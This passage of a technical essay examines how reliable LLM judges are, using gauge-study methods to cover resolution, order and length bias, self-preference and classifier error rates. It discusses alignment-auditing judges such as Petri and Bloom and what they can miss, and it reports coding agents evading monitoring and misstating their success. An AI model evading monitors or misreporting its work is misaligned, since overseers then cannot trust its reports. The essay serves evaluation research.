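Relative to the spread between systems, Arena-Hard has the best resolution, the screened set is second, and MT-Bench has the worst. The screened set has the worst resolution when measured in points, but it also spreads the systems over 2.63 points, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench.

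Using human graders would not remove the problem. On an older summarisation dataset, Anand compared raters' disagreement about whole systems with the real differences between those systems. The ratio of disagreement to real differences was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

### Published improvements and what papers disclose

To check whether this resolution is good enough, Anand sampled 320 of 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 and could code 312 of them. Of these, 227 used an LLM judge to compare systems. They contained 60 improvements that Anand could convert to the 0-to-5 scale, and the median was 0.28 points. This is smaller than every detectable difference in the study, including the 0.41 for AlpacaEval 2.

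The 17 improvements measured on MT-Bench itself give the fairest comparison. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54 points, the smallest difference MT-Bench can detect with 80 items. A smaller improvement may be real, but the benchmark can't distinguish it from a judge's preference for one system.

Two features of the calculation probably make the published results look worse than they are. First, the 0.54 comes from the nine-judge panel. Using the six-judge ceiling instead, with only V(MJ) changed, gives about 0.39, still more than twice the median improvement. Second, the formula treats the two systems as unrelated, but many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge is likely to react similarly to both versions, so that part of the error would cancel.

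Anand also tested pairs of samples from the same system, whose true difference is zero, and found a false difference only 2.5% of the time. This suggests that random error rarely produces false differences, but the test can't show whether a judge favours one system over another, because both samples in each pair came from the same system.

Most papers leave out details that a reader would need to check the resolution.

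| Detail | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of test items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of the order in which answers appear | 15.9% |

An AI model did this coding. A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with it on 88% of the entries, but used a looser standard for what counts as an exact version.

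A common way to estimate uncertainty is to resample the test items and see how much the score varies. This may understate the uncertainty because it leaves out variation from the choice of judge. In Anand's data, it gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, while the true detectable differences with a single judge were 0.58 to 1.24 points.

### Better rubrics and more varied models

Anand's rubric was deliberately generic. Anand also tested MT-Bench's more specific protocol, which has its own judging template, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding questions. With the same 33 questions, 38 systems and eight judges, the systems accounted for 8.4% of the variance, up from 4.8% with the generic rubric. The single-judge ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Anand changed the template, scale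 and reference answers together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

When the target is close to the ceiling, small errors in the estimates can greatly change the number of items needed. Before Anand matched the two sets of data, the ceiling for MT-Bench's own protocol was 0.804, and a single judge could reach 0.8 with 860 items. After matching, the ceiling was 0.798, so no number of items was enough to reach 0.8.

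The choice of models matters as much as the rubric. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems fell to 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench and 1.9% on the screened set. Arena-Hard still separated the models, with 15.7% of the variance coming from differences between them. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of benchmarks with long answers, reports a similar result. People and an LLM judge agreed less when comparing only the best systems, and more when the systems were very different.

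For this reason, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises a published claim that a reliability below 0.7 shows that a model cannot judge.

On some benchmarks, the choice of judge has very little effect on how models compare. In *GIM*, ability estimates from five judges had an average correlation of 0.996. Changing the judge moved the top eight configurations by at most three places, and no configuration moved by more than five. The judges agreed most on quantitative reasoning, where answers are easy to check, and least on whether a response followed the constraints in a request.

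### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Scoring answers one at a time is called pointwise grading, and choosing the better of two is pairwise grading. In a smaller, pairwise experiment, Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions. Four judges made each comparison twice in each order. For the 11 systems that remained after Anand removed incomplete data, the single-judge ceiling was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). Without the models from 2023, it was still 0.954 or 0.974, depending on which answer came first. The low ceilings in the main study therefore result from pointwise grading with a generic rubric and don't apply to LLM judges in general.

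Pairwise grading adds an error that depends on the order of the answers. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so it doesn't cancel when two systems are compared. Running every comparison in both orders balances it out but doubles the number of comparisons. The median of the 53 published win-rate improvements Anand found was 7.0 points, less than the 8.6-point advantage of coming first.

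Pairwise judges can miss small differences even with both orders and a ceiling of 0.986. Reliability was high partly because the systems' win rates varied so widely, from 10% to 87%. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference was 19.1 points for 30 items and 9.8 points for 805. At the benchmarks' usual sizes, 37 of the 53 published improvements were too small to detect.

Going by the variance components, the judge seems to matter more here than the few hundred items in a typical benchmark, to which Anand attributes the problem. V(MJ) was 0.0011, which alone gives a detectable difference of 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) = 0.092, or 9.2 points, compared with 9.8 points in total. More items would hardly help, whereas a second judge lowers the detectable difference to 7.1 points.

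Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found much larger disagreements between pairwise judges. In a preregistered study, five judges compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the rank correlation between each judge's ranking of the systems and the ranking from human votes.

| Judge | Rank correlation with human votes |
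|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 |

The five rankings differ enough to show that the interaction between models and judges is not negligible. GPT-6 Luna gave Anthropic's systems a win rate 24.5 points higher than human voters did, while Haiku gave them one 10.4 points lower.

More verdicts from the same judge often didn't help. Human voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems. With samples of up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet's verdicts didn't settle on the voters' choice for 6 pairs, Opus's for 8 and Luna's for 16. Haiku's and Flash-Lite's each settled on it for 22 pairs with 25 verdicts.

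Han and Kim's systems all date from 2025 and were probably closer in quality than Anand's, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result, but the other four judges still produced different rankings. The 0.986 result, which came from four judges and 11 very unequal systems, therefore may not hold for other judges or for systems closer in quality.

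Evidence on single responses is also mixed. *MENLO* (2025), a study of 47 languages, found that pairwise grading predicted people's preferences up to 18 percentage points more accurately than grading each response separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave tied scores to many pairs in which the reference favoured one response. When asked to compare the two directly, it picked the favoured response in 78.5% of those pairs.

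But *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found pointwise grading equally good or better on three datasets. It gave the judges five worked examples and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned it. If a judge assigns 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is 7.4. Fractional scores like this rarely tie.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant overall difference. Many of the models it tested gave every response the same pointwise score. Qwen 2.5 72B, which did vary its scores, agreed better with the reference labels on coherence when it graded pointwise (0.353 versus 0.245).

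Pairwise grading probably helps most when a judge's pointwise scores are too coarse, which would explain these results. A team can easily check whether its judge's scores are too coarse by counting how many different scores the judge uses and how often two responses tie.

### Small differences in alignment scores

Alignment reports often compare models whose scores are close. For its system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model and had one judge, Claude Mythos 5, score them all. That many sessions leave little random error, so the 95% confidence intervals can be narrow. But data from a single judge can't show how other judges would score each model, so the intervals can't include V(MJ).

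Suppose this judge's reactions to different models have a standard deviation of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale (an invented figure). Two models would have to differ by at least 0.28 points for a 95% test to detect the difference, however many sessions Anthropic ran. The slight regression from Opus 5 that the card reports may well be real, but the number of sessions alone can't establish it. The judge also scored several dozen kinds of behaviour. With 40 independent comparisons between two identical models, about two would show a significant difference at the 95% level by chance.

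Having other judges score the saved transcripts would be a good check because it needs no new sessions. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise and respond to physical risks, did this for five models. These are its accuracy scores on one of two tracks, in percent.

| Model | GPT-5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 55.5 |
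| EmbodiSafety-4B | 52.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5 | 50.5 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3 | 36.4 | 38.1 |

Claude Sonnet 5 scored every model about one point lower than GPT-5 did, so the gaps between models barely changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored three models higher and two lower. No score moved by more than 1.5 points, but the three models in the middle changed places. Applying Anand's formula to these 15 scores gives a smallest detectable difference of about 1.7 points from the choice of judge alone. This estimate is rough because it comes from only three judges, but it fits the rankings. The models that changed places were within 1.9 points of each other, and the top and bottom models kept their ranks.

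Zhang's safety rankings follow the same pattern when only the judge's prompt changes. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places, with average harmful rates only 1.9 percentage points apart. Their order depended on the prompt in 83.6% of resampled datasets. But in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures how readily models develop broad misbehaviour, two judges ranked eight models in the same order.

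A more recent example comes from Anthropic's tests of whether its models' internal activity shows that they treat a scenario as a test and act on that. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reports the share that score 6 or more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives this share as 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to rank them without evidence from other judges. Mythos 5.2's seven-point lead is more likely to hold with a different judge, but a second judge would have to score the same transcripts to confirm it.

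## Bias: systematic error and the reference needed to find it

Bias is the average difference between a grader's readings and the reference values for the same outputs. The invented Grader B had a bias of +1. Measuring bias requires reference values for at least a sample of the outputs, because comparing one grader with another can reveal a disagreement but not which grader is right.

Linearity concerns how bias changes along the scale. A judge might score mild responses a point too high and severe ones a point too low. Its average bias could then be zero even though most of its scores are wrong. NIST lists linearity under bias, along with drift and differences among gauges.

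Repeats can't reveal either fault, because the reference value and the bias both cancel when an analyst subtracts one reading from another.

In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, the judge preferred the human-made video 55.6% of the time when that video came first and 20.2% of the time when it came second. Repeated runs in the same order agreed closely. A researcher who repeated only one order would therefore have got a stable answer, but whether people or AI won would have depended on which order they used.

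### Scores that bunch towards the middle

The most commonly reported linearity fault is compression, where a judge avoids the ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines it in clinical scoring, where errors at the extremes matter most because they affect screening decisions. Compression also shrinks the measured gap between models. If one extra point of quality raises the judge's score by only 0.8 points, a true gap of 0.5 points appears as 0.4.

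*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared LLM judges with human markers on essays scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth.

Part of that pattern could come from errors in the human scores. The essays with the lowest human scores include some that the marker scored too low by chance. A perfect judge would score those higher, and so would seem generous to weak essays. It would also seem harsh on strong essays, because some of the highest human scores are too high by chance. To avoid this, the study used a second set of essays, each with two human scores. It sorted the essays by the first marker's score and compared the judges with the second marker, whose errors are unrelated to the sorting.

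### What can serve as a master part

The reference for a grader, equivalent to a factory's master part, is usually a set of human labels. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained annotators score each of 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and used the average as the reference. A more expert team scored 210 of the answers again, and the annotators matched that team's scores 91% of the time on average. Checking the annotators against a more expert team is a short version of the chain of comparisons that links a master part to a national standard.

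A second option is to build outputs with a known flaw. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) did this to test Bloom, an Anthropic tool that generates many scenarios around one behaviour and scores how strongly a model shows it. They wrote system prompts that gave a model ten different quirks, hid those prompts from the judge, and compared each quirky version with the ordinary model over 50 conversations. Bloom's scores clearly distinguished the quirky version from the ordinary model for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the quirky one.

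With a planted flaw, the researcher knows which model should score higher, but not by how much. Planting a flaw can therefore expose a judge that misses the behaviour, but not one that scores everything a point too high. Bloom's test also covers the whole procedure, including the model that runs the conversations, so a failure wouldn't necessarily come from the judge.

Researchers can also construct a pair whose true difference is zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two identical plain answers in both orders, and the judges declared a tie every time. But when only one answer in a pair displayed citations, the order affected the verdicts. A judge can therefore show no bias on one type of reference pair and still be biased on the outputs it will grade in use.

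Some studies use other models as the reference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures judges against "gold" verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. This method is cheap, but it can't reveal a bias that the gold judges share with the judge under test.

### Order of presentation

Concern about biased LLM judges goes back to the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that strong judges in that study matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. According to *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), the study also found that judges could favour an answer because of its position, length or author.

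A pairwise judge chooses a label such as A or B, and the probability it assigns to each label depends on the answers' position as well as their content. Content usually decides the verdict when one answer is much better, but position can tip it when the answers are close. This would explain why order bias varied with the gap in quality between answers in a study of 15 judges described in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*.

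Random noise can also reverse a verdict when the order changes, but there is a limit to how often. Suppose a judge picks a given answer with probability p, whatever the order. The chance that it picks different answers in two independent runs is:

**reversal rate = 2p(1 − p)**

Without an order effect, the reversal rate is never more than 50%, the value at p = 0.5, so a rate above 50% is evidence of an order effect. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer reverses its verdict every time the answers are swapped.

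*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal rate of 55.4% across four open-weight judges, and 78.8% for the Gemma 2 judge. Stronger judges seem to do better. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models.

The direction of the bias can differ between tasks, even for one judge. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model judged pairs of summaries, and swapping their order affected its verdict on 329 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 273 of those pairs, and whichever came first on 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position more strongly, by 794 pairs to 1. A correction for order that works on one task could make the results worse on another.

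Judges that score one answer at a time can also have an order bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores affects the scores judges give. Order bias isn't always large, though. When judges ranked five answers at once in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the answer in each position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias.

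Running every comparison in both orders balances out position bias, but it can also discard information. Awuni and colleagues count a pair as a tie if the judge's verdict reverses when the order is swapped, which removes any real preference the judge had on that pair. They counted more than half of their pairs as ties for this reason.

### Length

Longer answers often get higher scores, but they may also be better. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the longer answer won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. This advantage is too small to explain the study's rankings, and some or all of it could reflect real quality.

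A cleaner test of length bias adds words without adding content. Yang and colleagues padded answers with fixed, harmless text. On their measure, length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that LLM judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once they accounted for the human scores. Either the longer answers were better, or the annotators liked length as much as the judges did. Human labels can't separate these explanations, because using them as the reference counts any bias that annotators and judges share as quality.

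Overall agreement with people can also hide differences between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds a length bias in three of its four judges but not in the fourth, Skywork, and warns against choosing a judge solely by its agreement with people.

### Preference for own and related outputs

If a judge gives its own answers high scores, they may simply be good answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the two possibilities with a regression:

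**judge's score = leniency + slope × reference score + self-bias + family bias + error**

The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when a related model wrote it. In the paper's illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25. If two answers both have a reference score of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

Among nine judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were around 0.02, about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0.

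There are at least three ways in which such a preference could arise, and they call for different remedies.

One explanation for apparent self-preference is that the judge can't solve the problem. A judge that answered a question wrongly may also choose a wrong answer when grading, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer just as often, authorship isn't the cause. Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting this control.

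The remainder was uneven. The table gives results for five judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which each judge had between 50 and 145 wrong answers.

| Judge | Average probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
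| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

The two largest models still substantially preferred their own answers, so the average of 10.4% is no reason to assume that a capable judge is neutral.

A second cause is information about authorship. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges weren't told which model had produced a response. Judges scored a response higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, even if the label was false. Removing the labels is an easy way to fix this.

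A judge's preference for familiar text is harder to remove. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family as to text from other families. When they controlled for this probability, the judges' estimated preference for their own family fell by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that hiding model names won't be enough if a judge favours text that resembles what it would have written.

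Awuni and colleagues also show how easily an analyst can mistake quality for bias. Their Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and other families' answers 46.0% on average, an apparent bias of 16 points. A better estimate compares the Qwen judge's 62.0% with the 54.4% that judges from other families gave Qwen's answers, which leaves a bias of 7.6 points. The Yi judge showed almost no bias by the first method, because Yi's answers were weak, but 7.6 points by the second. The corrected estimates for all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

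Other measured effects are smaller. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures personality traits in models' answers, replaced a Gemini annotator with a Claude one. Relative to GPT models, the trait scores of Gemini models fell by 0.025 and those of Claude models rose by 0.016.

### Constant and model-dependent bias

Grader B's constant error cancelled out in a comparison of two models, but Grader C's favouritism didn't. Suppose models X and Y are equally good, and a perfect grader would give both an average of 7.0. A grader that is half a point too harsh on everything and favours Y's family by 0.3 points gives X 6.5 and Y 6.8. Subtracting one score from the other removes the harshness but leaves a false difference of 0.3 points.

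More questions make this worse. Suppose the difference between the two models' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Questions | Standard error of the gap | Typical 95% interval | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | −0.29 to 0.89 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.59 | 52% |
| 400 | 0.075 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.27 to 0.33 | nearly 100% |

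Because the judge is biased, a larger test makes the researcher more confident in a difference that doesn't exist. With an unbiased judge, the last column would be 5% in every row.

If the researcher adds a second judge that favours X by 0.3 points, the two judges' gaps are 0.3 and −0.3, and their average is correctly zero. But the researcher would get the same readings if X really were 0.3 points better, the second judge were accurate and the first favoured Y by 0.6. The scores show that the judges treat the models differently, but the researcher needs a reference to determine which judge is at fault. The same limit applies to the estimates of Awuni and colleagues, which measure each judge against the other three.

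Knowing which company made the judge is also not a reliable way to predict the direction of its bias, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems in Han and Kim's study.

Detecting a difference of 0.3 points between a judge's biases for two models can take well over 100 human labels per model. Suppose the judge's score minus the human label has a standard deviation of one point across responses. With n labelled responses from each model, the estimated difference in bias has a standard error of √(2/n). An estimate of 0.3 becomes significant at about 86 labels per model, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 takes about 175.

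Constant bias still matters when the absolute score is used. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed LLMs on a hate speech scale calibrated with human ratings, and every LLM flagged content more readily than the median person. A published rate of hateful outputs would then depend heavily on who or what did the rating. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges' average severity was spread over 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human markers differed by 0.7% to 1.0%. This gap is too large to be explained by a panel of judges having a wider spread than a pair of markers.

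### How developers have checked auditing judges

Automated alignment audits rely on LLM judges to read far more transcripts than people could. Anthropic designed Petri so that its judges pass the most worrying transcripts to human reviewers. The reviewers can catch a judge that scores transcripts as worse than they are, but they won't normally see the transcripts that the judge wrongly scored as harmless.

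Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand for Bloom, covering 12 behaviours, and compared 11 judges with their labels. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's prompt using mistakes that these two models made, which probably raised both correlations.

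A rank correlation can't detect constant bias. If Opus had scored every transcript two points too high, the correlation would still be 0.86, but the bias would affect Bloom's main result, the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus and the human labels agreed best in the low and high groups, and the few large disagreements had no common pattern. This is reassuring about the judge overall, but it can't rule out a bias on one behaviour, since each behaviour had only three or four transcripts on average.

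Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, with co-authors from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, checked Petri's judges in more detail in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). One author rated 65 transcripts from 1 to 10 for how clearly the model stated that it was being tested. Some judges scored only this quality in each call, while others scored about forty qualities at once, as Petri does by default.

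| Judge | Qualities per call | Rank correlation | Average absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | one | 0.80 | 1.45 | −0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | one | 0.82 | 1.60 | −0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | all | 0.76 | 1.97 | −1.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | one | 0.70 | 1.52 | −0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | all | 0.49 | 2.71 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | one | 0.25 | 2.80 | −1.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | all | 0.16 | 3.08 | −2.80 |

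Every judge scored too low on average. Asking Opus 5 about one quality at a time removed most of its bias, but its typical error was still 1.60 points. These errors largely cancelled out when averaged, so it is much better at estimating a group's average than at scoring one transcript.

Ahlqvist and colleagues took the 65 transcripts from the 72, out of 352, that at least one judge had flagged, so these figures don't cover cases that every judge missed. The rater saw the judges' scores and explanations, which may have raised the agreement, but didn't know which judge had given which score or which model had produced a transcript. The transcripts came from four models under two conditions, and some groups had as few as three transcripts, too few to tell whether a judge's bias depends on the model.

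The labels covered only awareness of being tested. For overall misbehaviour, Ahlqvist and colleagues kept the judge that scores everything at once, because that score summarises the others. One component of overall misbehaviour is following a user over the system prompt, and on this the two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, differed sharply about Claude Opus 4.8. In the more realistic audits, GPT-5.6 Sol gave it scores of 5 or more 17 times, while Opus 5 never scored it above 4. Opus 5 may be lenient towards a related model, or GPT-5.6 Sol may be too strict. Human labels for those transcripts would help to decide between these explanations.

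*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), also from the UK AI Security Institute, analyses such data with a single statistical model that treats both people and LLM judges as graders. A constant bias appears as a grader effect, and favouritism as an interaction between grader and evaluated model. In one example, agreement between graders is worse than chance but rises substantially after the analyst subtracts each grader's average harshness, because the graders mostly agree about which answers are better but use different parts of the scale. All of the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure any real judge.

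### Noise in the human labels

Human labels contain errors too, and these limit how well any judge can appear to perform. If the errors are independent, the correlation between judge and label is:

**observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge reliability × label reliability)**

If each person's labels have a reliability of 0.5, two people's labels would correlate at 0.5 with each other, and a perfect judge's would correlate at 0.71 with either person's. A judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other.

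Yang and colleagues compared judges with this kind of ceiling, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On PandaLM, kappa was 0.920 between people and 0.753 for the best judge, so the judge had clear room to improve. On a set of technical support answers, kappa was only 0.562 between people and 0.620 for the best judge, so those labels are too noisy to show how much better a judge could become.

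Random label errors do less harm to an estimate of average bias, because they cancel as the sample grows, but they can create a false self-bias. Suppose a judge's own answers really are 0.4 points better than the others, the judge scores everything correctly, and half of the variance in the labels within each group is noise. The noise halves the slope in the regression, so the reference scores account for only 0.2 of the 0.4 points, and the other 0.2 is counted as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their three annotators all gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28 because most scores were high. The study's results were similar with other models' scores as the reference, which makes noise in the human labels a less likely explanation.

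Researchers sometimes keep only the items on which people agree. Awuni and colleagues had two annotators label 400 pairs, and the two agreed on 266. Using only those 266 gives a cleaner reference, but it removes the difficult pairs, where a judge's bias is most likely to decide the verdict. Some of the excluded pairs may also have had no single right answer, which is a problem of validity that more careful labelling can't solve.

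A check that uses a single annotator, such as the check of Petri's judges, cannot separate the judge's errors from the annotator's. A second person rating even 30 of the 65 transcripts would give a rough idea of how much of the 1.45-point error comes from the labels.

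## Pass-or-fail graders: misses, false alarms and corrected rates

Safety classifiers and many LLM judges give a verdict, such as harmful or harmless, instead of a score. Their miss rate is the share of bad outputs they pass as good, and their false alarm rate is the share of good outputs they flag as bad.

A grader with little bias can still get many verdicts wrong, because misses and false alarms cancel out in the overall rate. In the study by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier gave almost the same rate of successful attacks as the human labeller. But it missed 35 of the 48 successful attacks (a 73% miss rate) and flagged 45 of the 992 failed ones (a 4.5% false alarm rate).

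The variance analysis also works poorly for verdicts. A judge that calls a response harmful in half its runs has a repeat variance of 0.25, while one that does so in 5% of runs has a variance of 0.05. Repeat noise depends on how close the response is to the judge's cut-off, so a single V(E) can't describe it.

### The attribute agreement study

Factories call a property an attribute if the gauge only sorts it into categories. The AIAG manual, written by Down and colleagues, describes a separate study for such gauges. In its example, a part must measure between 0.45 and 0.55. Three inspectors each judge 50 parts three times with a go/no-go gauge. The team determines the correct verdicts only afterwards, with a more precise instrument, so that they can't influence anyone's judgment. Sixteen parts are bad and 34 are good. In a study of harmfulness, experts would have to supply the correct verdicts.

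The study first checks whether each inspector gives the same verdict each time they judge a part. Inspector A did so all three times on 42 parts, B on 45 and C on 40. All nine verdicts agreed on 39 parts.

Next, it compares the inspectors with each other, using Cohen's kappa:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A and B agreed on 141 of 150 verdicts, or 94%. A rejected a third of the parts and B slightly fewer, so two people rejecting parts at random at those rates would have agreed 56% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.86.

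Finally, the team compares each inspector's verdicts with the reference verdicts. Effectiveness here is the share of parts that an inspector judged correctly all three times.

| Inspector | Effectiveness | Kappa with the reference | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 0.88 | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| B | 90% | 0.92 | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| C | 80% | 0.77 | 12.5% | 8.8% |

B looks best, but the test used only 50 parts. The 95% intervals for effectiveness are 78% to 97% for B and 66% to 90% for C, so the team couldn't conclude that B was more effective than C. No inspector met all three of the manual's suggested pass marks, which cover effectiveness and the two error rates.

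These inspectors were right whenever their repeated verdicts agreed. An LLM judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, so comparing its verdicts with the reference matters more than checking whether they agree with each other.

OpenAI's classifier agreed with the human labels on 92% of the responses, but its kappa was only 0.21. Calling every response a failed attack would have given 95% agreement.

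### Why borderline cases must be added

All the inspectors' disagreements and errors involved just 11 of the 50 parts, each within 0.016 of a limit. The team had chosen about a quarter of its parts from near the lower limit and another quarter from near the upper one. Down and colleagues call a random sample with borderline parts added a "salted sample". They warn that a random sample from a much better process would contain no borderline parts, so every inspector would appear perfect.

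A random sample of answers is less useful for testing a grader when the model under test is safer. If nearly all of the model's answers are plain refusals or harmless advice, a careful classifier and a crude one will score about the same. A useful study needs answers that partly comply or that bury harmful content in disclaimers.

If the reference values lie on a scale, a factory can also find the gauge's actual cut-off. Minitab's *Data requirements for the AIAG method for an attribute gage study* asks for at least eight parts at roughly equal intervals, each measured 20 times. The gauge must always reject the part at one end, always accept the part at the other, and give mixed results for those in between. In the manual's example, the lower limit is −0.010 but the gauge accepts half the parts at −0.0123, so it has a bias of 0.0023. The more steeply acceptance rises from 0% to 100% along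 the scale, the more repeatable the gauge is.

A team could do the same with eight responses of increasing severity and 20 verdicts on each. This would show whether the judge's cut-off matches the policy's, provided that experts can agree on the order and spacing of the responses. With a deterministic classifier, the count would jump straight from 0 flags to 20, which would locate the cut-off but give no information about noise.

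### When failures are rare

Inspector B found 93.8% of the bad parts and wrongly rejected 2.0% of the good ones. In the study, 45 of B's 47 "bad" verdicts were right. Down and colleagues then suppose that the factory improves its process until only 0.27% of parts are bad. Out of 100,000 parts, B would reject 253 of the 270 bad ones and about 1,995 of the 99,730 good ones. Only 11% of the rejected parts would be bad, although B's error rates haven't changed.

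The manual's calculation probably exaggerates, because B's error rates would change. Both of B's false alarms were on good parts very close to a limit, and the improved process would make few such parts. A salted sample is good for comparing inspectors, but it overstates how often they will be wrong on ordinary parts. The same is true of a grader tested on deliberately difficult responses.

The basic arithmetic holds for any false alarm rate. The table shows what share of flagged outputs are bad for a grader that misses 5% of bad outputs.

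| True failure rate | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 68% | 51% |
| 2% | 66% | 28% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 9% | 5% |

Alignment evaluations now often report rates in the lower rows. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research group Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions (about 170), and of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. A grader with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 85 sessions even if no agent had done anything wrong.

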